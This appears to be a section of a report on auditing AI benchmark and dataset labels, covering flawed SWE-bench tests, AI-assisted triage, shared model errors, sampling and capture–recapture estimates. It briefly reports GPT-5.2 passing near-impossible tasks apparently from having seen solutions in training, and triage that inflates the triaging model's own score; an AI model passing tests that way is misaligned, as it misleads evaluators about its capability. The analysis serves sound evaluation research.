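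Early users of SWE-bench found tests that rejected correct solutions and requests too vague to have one right solution. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had experienced engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers independently reviewing each task. OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), its o3 model did not consistently solve 138 of the tasks over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked every issue that any engineer reported.

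| Finding | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too broad | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Total flawed** | **59.4%** | **82** |

A test is too strict if it requires a particular way of solving the problem. One task asked for the diagram tool pyreverse to show the data types that programmers write in their code. The developers' own solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the name isn't in the request. A model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails with an import error before the tests check its work.

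A test is too broad if it checks for things the task doesn't describe. Another task is based on a single change in which the developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three reported problems with one function. The task describes only the last of them, a missing root of zero, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum if the engineers' verdicts are right, because nobody rechecked the other 362 in this audit. Since o3 consistently passed those, few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable solution. But some could easily have tests that are too lenient and accept incomplete work, and a search that starts from failures will miss them.

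If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could solve at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. A flawed test can therefore reward a model for having seen the solution in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

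The three engineers who reviewed each task in 2024 may have missed these faults because they had to notice an unexplained function name among many lines of test code. The 2026 audit started from tasks that a strong model had already failed, where an import error in a failed attempt shows which name is missing.

### SWE-bench Pro and agents that run code

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them in its public part. The best models' scores on these rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of this benchmark too, in which AI agents did much of the work:

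1. An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for each task. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They had the project's full code and could run tests, open files and examine why the models' attempts had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks.
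3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They referred disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. This route found 249 broken tasks.

The agents can run code, which gives them an advantage over a model that only writes critiques. An agent that suspects the pyreverse tests are too strict could search the project for `get_annotation` and find that it does not exist. It could then rename the function in a working solution to that and see whether the tests pass. If they do, the researcher can check this result instead of relying on the agent's opinion. Access to the files also prevents false alarms, because a request that looks vague may be clear to anyone who has seen how the project handles similar cases.

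The engineers were stricter than the agents and more often reported several faults in one task. The two groups differed most over lenient tests, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (30) for the agent route.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 | 286 |
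| Tasks judged broken | 82 | 200 by the agent route, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27% and 34% |
| Tasks not examined closely | 362 | 445 |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken. The estimate lies between the two results and makes no allowance for broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed. If 10% of those 445 were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. An engineer review of a random 100 of the 445 would have shown whether the filter missed many.

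The engineers' confirmation of the agents' result was also not fully independent. Every task in their batch had already failed the filter, and they had trained on a list of typical faults, so they would expect to find something wrong. They first formed their own opinion from the task, the tests and the developers' solution, which is good practice, but they could then read the automated analysis before assigning a label. Five engineers who read the same analysis may all repeat its mistakes.

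No flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label. This could mean that the filter was excellent or that the engineers expected to find faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which they were, would have helped to show which explanation was right. Publishing the engineers' labels from before and after they saw the analysis would also have helped.

These doubts affect the exact percentage more than the conclusion. Even the lower count of 200 means that more than a quarter of the tasks may score a model incorrectly, and other people can verify the faults. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, because the tests in open-source projects were written to check one change.

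### Errors that models share

Acting only when several models reject the same label reduces false alarms much less than it might seem, because models share errors. In the Colombian law test, the models' wrong answers matched 87% of the time, compared with the third expected if two models picked at random among the three wrong options.

Suppose 5% of an answer key is wrong and two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent and they choose wrong options at random, then when they agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is wrong over 70% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 12% of the questions, and choose the same wrong option on 87% of those, such an agreement means the key is wrong less than 30% of the time. In that case, the second model adds little evidence of an error in the key, even though two matching answers appear to be twice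 as much evidence as one.

Letting the models discuss an item does not make them independent. In the medical discussions Zhu and colleagues examined, models repeated their initial views in 98.4% of cases instead of going back to the evidence, and an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 5.1% of cases. These figures are approximate because the auditor supplied them.

Comparing the models' reasons is more useful than taking a majority vote. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) break several models' solutions into steps and find the point where they diverge. Another model then judges which of the next steps is better supported. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, this method chose the right answer 65% of the time. The average gain over all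 problems was only about 3 percentage points, and the tests used small models.

The same idea could save experts time. A reviewer who learns that two solutions first differ over whether a deadline includes weekends can settle that point without reading both in full. But if every model makes the same wrong step, comparing their solutions won't reveal it.

### How triage can favour the model that does it

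People may accept claims in a fluent critique that they should have checked. CriticGPT's results provide some evidence of this. Contractors who edited its critiques removed many false claims, but their final versions still contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than critiques by contractors who worked alone.

Rechecking only the labels that differ from a model's answers moves the labels towards those answers, even when reviewers are careful. This improves the labels where the model is right. But wrong labels that match the model's answers stay in place, and when a reviewer mistakenly changes a correct label, the new label matches the model's wrong answer.

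Suppose 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong. Two models, A and B, are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes. Experts review the 220 labels that differ from model A's answers, and the project then scores both models against the revised labels. A careful reviewer decides 90% of the 220 cases correctly. A deferential reviewer accepts model A's answer in 95% of the cases where it is right, but also in 30% of the cases where it is wrong.

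| | Labels wrong | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 10.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| After a careful review | 3.7% | 87.0% | 82.4% |
| After a deferential review | 6.0% | 90.1% | 80.8% |

Both reviews improve the labels, but they also make model A score higher than an equally good rival. With the deferential review, the gap is more than 9 points. In a real benchmark, models similar to A would share some of its advantage. The same concern applies to HLE-Verified, since AI models helped to question its old answers and propose new ones.

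The precautions against anchoring in adjudication also work here. Reviewers should also check the critique's specific claim, for instance by running the code or finding the sentence in a guideline. When choosing items to review, it helps to use models from several developers, leave out the model under test, and include some labels that no model disputes.

### Choosing between research proposals

An agent can't run a program to check whether one research idea is more promising than another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

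Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The discussion and the confidence filter together raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%, and requiring the two-point gap helped raise it to 77%.

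Although these were the clearest cases, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice only 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Most other models scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best at practical tasks. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions.

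TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% is also an estimate, and agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

If a model used for triage objects to 40% of the labels that researchers are strongly confident in, most of its objections will probably waste their time. Researchers sometimes disagreed with each other because one of them had misread a proposal. A model could usefully look for such mistakes by checking whether a researcher's stated reason matches the proposal, and leave the choice between proposals to the researchers.

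## Estimating the errors that remain and spending expert time

After triage, experts have rechecked only the flagged labels. To estimate how many errors remain, the project also has to sample the unflagged ones.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged labels separately

Suppose an AI model flags 20% of a project's labels. Experts check a random sample from each group and find that half of the flagged labels are wrong, along with 4% of the unflagged ones. The overall error rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each group:

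error rate = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.10 + 0.032 = 13.2%

If experts then correct every flagged label perfectly, 3.2% of all the labels are still wrong.

Checking only flagged labels cannot give either figure. If 15% of the unflagged labels were wrong instead of 4%, the flagged sample would look the same, but 12% of all the labels would still be wrong after the corrections.

In *SynthAVE*, a panel of AI judges contradicted 11.1% of 12,726 product labels, and about 66.8% of the contradicted labels were wrong. If those were the only errors, the original labels would be 92.6% accurate. An expert then checked 400 labels that the panel had accepted, including 300 on which the judges had been divided. The expert rejected 12, all from those 300. Including the errors implied by this sample lowered the estimated accuracy of the original labels to 90.5%. After experts ruled on the contradicted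 labels, the estimated accuracy was 97.9%.

The paper gives a 95% interval of 96.7% to 99.0% for the dataset's accuracy, which is too narrow because it assumes that labels the panel agreed on unanimously contain no errors. The expert checked 100 of these labels and found no errors, so by the rule of three up to 3% could be wrong. These labels make up 36% of the dataset, so the true accuracy could be about a percentage point lower.

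Some checks also leave some labels undecided. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), AI agents recalculated the answers to 1,047 medical test questions. For 286 questions (27.3%), the agents either contradicted the original answer or found no valid answer, and they could not agree on another 160. If they were right about the 286, the error rate is between 27.3% and 42.6%, depending on how many of the 160 answers are wrong.

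### Dividing the checks between groups

If experts will correct every flagged label, the whole sample should come from the unflagged ones. In the example, checking 400 unflagged labels would measure the remaining 3.2% error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

If experts can't correct every flagged label, the sample has to include both flagged and unflagged labels. The estimate is most precise when the number of checks in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate. The square root is largest when half of the labels are wrong, which is when the result of each check is hardest to predict. In the example, the flagged group's weight is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 and the unflagged group's is 0.80 × 0.196 = 0.157, so 39% of the checks go to flagged labels. Measuring the overall error rate to within 2 percentage points then takes about 630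 checks, compared with 1,100 for a simple random sample.

A project does not know the error rates in advance, but it can update its estimates as experts check labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that does this on 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya. The method typically needed 603 expert checks to measure the error rate to within 2 percentage points, compared with 814 when it chose labels at random. An earlier method, which chose labels in proportion to how likely they seemed to be wrong, typically had not reached that precision after 5,000 checks. It probably checked too few labels from large groups that seemed to have few errors.

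Lin and colleagues also give priority to labels whose correction would most change the final result. Here the result is a diversity score, which matters because landowners can receive payments for biodiversity. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common species hardly changes the score. The original labels gave a score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after expert correction.

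Reviewers should not know which labels the AI model flagged, because they may read an unflagged label less carefully. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software faults, had two people review 600 bug reports that its filter had discarded, without showing them the model's decisions. The filter initially discarded 6,729 reports, so even a 1% error rate would mean that about 67 were wrongly discarded, compared with the 264 that the study kept.

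A sample can also miss errors that are visible only when someone compares many items. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.1% in a sample of 16,000 documents and 8.97% in a full review of the same training data. Random sampling error would explain a difference of only about 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture uses the number of errors that two reviewers both found to estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use it to count animals. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its use in software inspection to 1992.

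Suppose reviewers A and B search the same labels separately. A finds 40 errors and B finds 30, of which 12 are the same. B therefore found 12 of A's 40 errors, or 30%. If B found 30% of all errors, the total is:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so an estimated 42 are still unfound.

This estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 12. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer an interval to a single number. Here the 95% interval is roughly 65 to 129 errors, so 7 to 71 could remain unfound. Chapman's correction, which is common for small samples, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, giving an estimate of 97. It also works when the reviewers find no errors in common, whereas the simple formula would divide by zero.

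The method assumes independence: B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. Suppose there are 100 errors, half of them easy. A finds 35 easy and 5 hard ones, and B finds 28 easy and 2 hard ones. They will have about 20 in common, so the estimate is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 errors in total. Together they have found 50 errors, so they expect 10 more when 50 remain.

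Errors that neither reviewer can recognise do not affect the estimate. For example, if neither knows the rule about infants and water, 50 more wrong labels of that kind would not change the result.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured this effect by simulating inspections of documents with 30 defects. When each inspector had a 72% chance of finding any defect, the typical Chapman estimate was correct. When 20 of the defects were hard and each inspector had only an 8% chance of finding each one, the typical estimate was 14. They still recommend Chapman's version for deciding whether to inspect a document again, because a poor estimate can lead to the right decision.

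False alarms instead raise the estimate. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, use a related formula for many reviewers, based on how many errors only one person found. In their simulation of 100 errors, reviewers found 83 and raised 180 flags in total, and 30 of the errors had only one flag. The estimate was 83 / (1 − 30/180), or about 100. When reviewers also flagged 1% of the correct records by mistake, the estimate rose to 131, because the formula treats every record flagged by only one person as a hard-to-find error, even if it is a false alarm.

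For *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of software bugs, a person and an AI agent separately checked the same 100 entries. The person rejected 12 and the agent rejected 17, including 6 that both rejected. If every rejection was right, the capture–recapture estimate is 12 × 17 / 6 = 34 wrong entries. If only the person's rejections were right and the person missed nothing, 12 entries are wrong. A project should therefore settle the disputed rejections before calculating the estimate.

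Planting known errors avoids the need to assume independence. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the AI reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. As with gold items, the result applies to a project's real errors only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

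### One budget for 1,000 items

Suppose a project needs yes-or-no safety labels for 1,000 chatbot answers. The inputs are illustrative:

- Experts earn $120 an hour. A label takes 5 minutes and costs $10.
- A second look, either to adjudicate a disagreement or to check a label against evidence, takes 15 minutes and costs $30. It gives the right label 95% of the time.
- Experts share the blind spot from the earlier example. They are right 95% of the time on 900 ordinary answers and 30% of the time on 100 hard ones.
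- AI triage costs $500. It flags 70% of wrong labels and 15% of right ones.

| Plan | Second looks | Total cost | Errors left | Extra cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, no checks | 0 | $10,000 | 115 | |
| Three labels with a vote | 0 | $30,000 | 85 | $665 |
| Two labels, with adjudication of disagreements | 128 | $23,800 | 58 | $241 |
| One label, with triage and evidence checks | 213 | $16,900 | 45 | $99 |

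The last column shows each plan's extra cost over the first plan, divided by the number of errors it removes. Voting is the worst choice here because it costs the most and adds errors on the hard answers. Triage with evidence checks is the cheapest of the three and leaves the fewest errors.

The ranking by remaining errors depends mainly on who shares the blind spot. If the AI model shares it, the model might flag 90% of the wrong labels on ordinary answers but only 20% on hard ones, which is 47% overall. Without a blind spot, experts might be wrong equally often, on 11.5% of answers, but their mistakes would be independent.

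| Errors left | Only experts share the blind spot | Experts and AI share it | No blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels with a vote | 85 | 85 | 37 |
| Two labels, with adjudication | 58 | 58 | 23 |
| One label, with triage | 45 | 70 | 45 |

When the AI model has no blind spot, triage leaves the most errors but is still the cheapest method per error removed. A project therefore needs to test how many errors its model misses before relying on one label per item.

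A simple rule shows where second looks are worthwhile. For yes-or-no labels, the average number of errors removed per second look is:

share of labels that are wrong − share of second looks that are wrong

In the original triage plan, 38% of the flagged labels are wrong, so rechecking 100 of them corrects about 38 errors and introduces about 5, a net reduction of about 33. Only 4.4% of the unflagged labels are wrong, so rechecking them would introduce slightly more errors than it removed. The project should check unflagged labels only to measure the error rate, and have another expert confirm each apparent error, because the reviewers' false alarms would otherwise roughly double the measured rate.

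Checking 200 unflagged labels and confirming the apparent errors costs about $6,500, which brings the triage plan's total to about $23,400. The other plans need a similar sample of labels the annotators agreed on.

### Cutting redundant labels

Projects that collect many labels per item can save money by cancelling some of those labels. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied 94 annotators who gave more than a million answers to questions about objects in street images, such as whether an object was a human being. Each question received 5 to 12 answers, which took 0.9 seconds each on average.

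A minority report is an answer that differs from the final majority. Liao and colleagues trained a model to predict minority reports from how ambiguous the image was and how often the annotator had disagreed before. In a simulation, cancelling the planned answers most likely to be minority reports removed 35% of the repeat answers and saved about 92 hours of work, while more than 99.9% of the majority votes stayed the same. Cancelling answers at random changed more of the majority votes.

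The method is hard to transfer to expert labelling. It cancels an answer only after a question has at least three other answers that mostly agree, so it would cancel nothing in a project that buys two or three labels per item. The model also needs a long record of each annotator, and these annotators averaged about 11,000 answers each.

Third, the study measures quality against the majority vote, not the truth. If most physicians mark the constipation answer safe, the model may cancel the paediatrician's label because it predicts that the paediatrician will disagree. The majority vote stays the same, so this would count as a success in the simulation. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that answers outside the majority can contain useful information.

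Experts can still save time by deciding item by item whether another label is needed. The plan with two labels does this by giving an item a second look only when the annotators disagree.

### What a dataset should disclose

A buyer can't judge a dataset from a phrase such as "expert-verified". Klie and colleagues list several documentation templates, including datasheets and data statements. These mostly cover bias, annotators' backgrounds, intended use and the origin of the data. They found no checklist for overall quality management. A useful one would include:

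| What to disclose | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| The written standard and its version | What each label means, and whether early and late labels followed the same rules |
| Annotators' specialities, selection tests, method of pay and rules on AI use | Whether the annotators could recognise an error and had time to look for it |
| Every individual label, with reasons and abstentions | Which items were disputed, and how strongly |
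| How the project settled disagreements, and on how many items | How much depends on a vote or on one person |
| The kind of outside evidence for each label | Whether a label rests on a proof, a source or only an opinion |
| Which AI models proposed, flagged or checked labels | Which models may score too well on the dataset |
| Separate error rates for flagged and unflagged labels, with sample sizes and intervals | How many errors probably remain |
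| Items that the project dropped or could not decide | Whether the published items are easier than the original ones |
| Corrections since release | Whether two published scores used the same labels |

A project that can't publish all its data can still publish its procedures, counts and error rates. Patient records, for example, are private, and a benchmark's answers may have to stay secret so that developers do not train models on them.

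For the triage plan, the most important part of the disclosure could be as short as this:

> One physician labelled each of 1,000 answers. An AI model flagged 213 labels, and a second physician checked each of these against a guideline and changed 83. Reviewers also checked a random 200 of the 787 unflagged labels and confirmed 9 errors.

From this, a reader can calculate that about 35 of the 787 unflagged labels (about 4.5%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 66 labels. The reader can also see that nobody measured how often the second physician was wrong about the flagged labels.
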